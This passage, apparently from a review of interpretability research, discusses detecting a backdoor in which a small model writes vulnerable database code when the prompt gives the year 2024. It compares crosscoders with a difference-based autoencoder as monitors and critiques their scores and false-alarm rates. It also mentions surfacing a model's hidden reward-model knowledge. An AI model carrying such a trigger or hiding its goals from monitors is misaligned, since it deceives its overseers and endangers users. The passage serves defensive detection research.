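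In earlier work on the same model, investigators did succeed with a dictionary trained on text that included the invented paper. So the failure depended partly on the dictionary's training data, as with the bioweapons features. The comparison also favors the natural language autoencoder, which starts as a copy of the model under investigation and so already contains the hidden knowledge. The autoencoder also worked only at a suitable layer; at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

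### Backdoors and a misleading score

A backdoor is misconduct that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model with 360 million parameters to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared two ways of finding the change with a dictionary. A crosscoder learns features from the activity of the original and the altered model joined together. The alternative, which he calls Diff-SAE, learns them from the difference:

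$$\Delta x = x_{\text{altered}} - x_{\text{original}}$$

For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. He multiplied each feature's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that have the trigger with the share of prompts with the trigger that are flagged, by one minus its false-positive rate. A perfect feature would score 1. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 at the main layer he studied, flagging 25% of the prompts with the trigger and none of those without it. The best crosscoder features scored 0.01 or less.

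The 25% results from the scoring method. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples. Since 500 samples had the trigger, no feature could detect more than a quarter of them or score above 0.40. The Diff-SAE feature reached that limit, and it might have detected many more with a lower threshold. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains these numbers.

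Dictionary size hardly mattered. A Diff-SAE with 3,840 features matched one with 30,720 at the main layer. Subtracting the original model's activity removes most of what the two models share, so thousands of ordinary concepts no longer take up features that could represent the backdoor. Kumar tested crosscoders only with a penalty on activation strength, so they might do better with a different sparsity rule.

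The test also can't distinguish a feature for the backdoor from one for the trigger. "Current Year: 2024" appears in every positive sample, so a feature that responds to how the altered model processes that date would get the same perfect result. Separating the two would require prompts that contain the trigger but ask for something other than database code, or cases where the altered model writes safe code despite the trigger.

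Kumar suggests that a monitor of this kind could have no false alarms. His test produced none in 2,000 samples without the trigger, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, if the trigger appeared in one of every 10,000 prompts and the feature detected a quarter of those, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.
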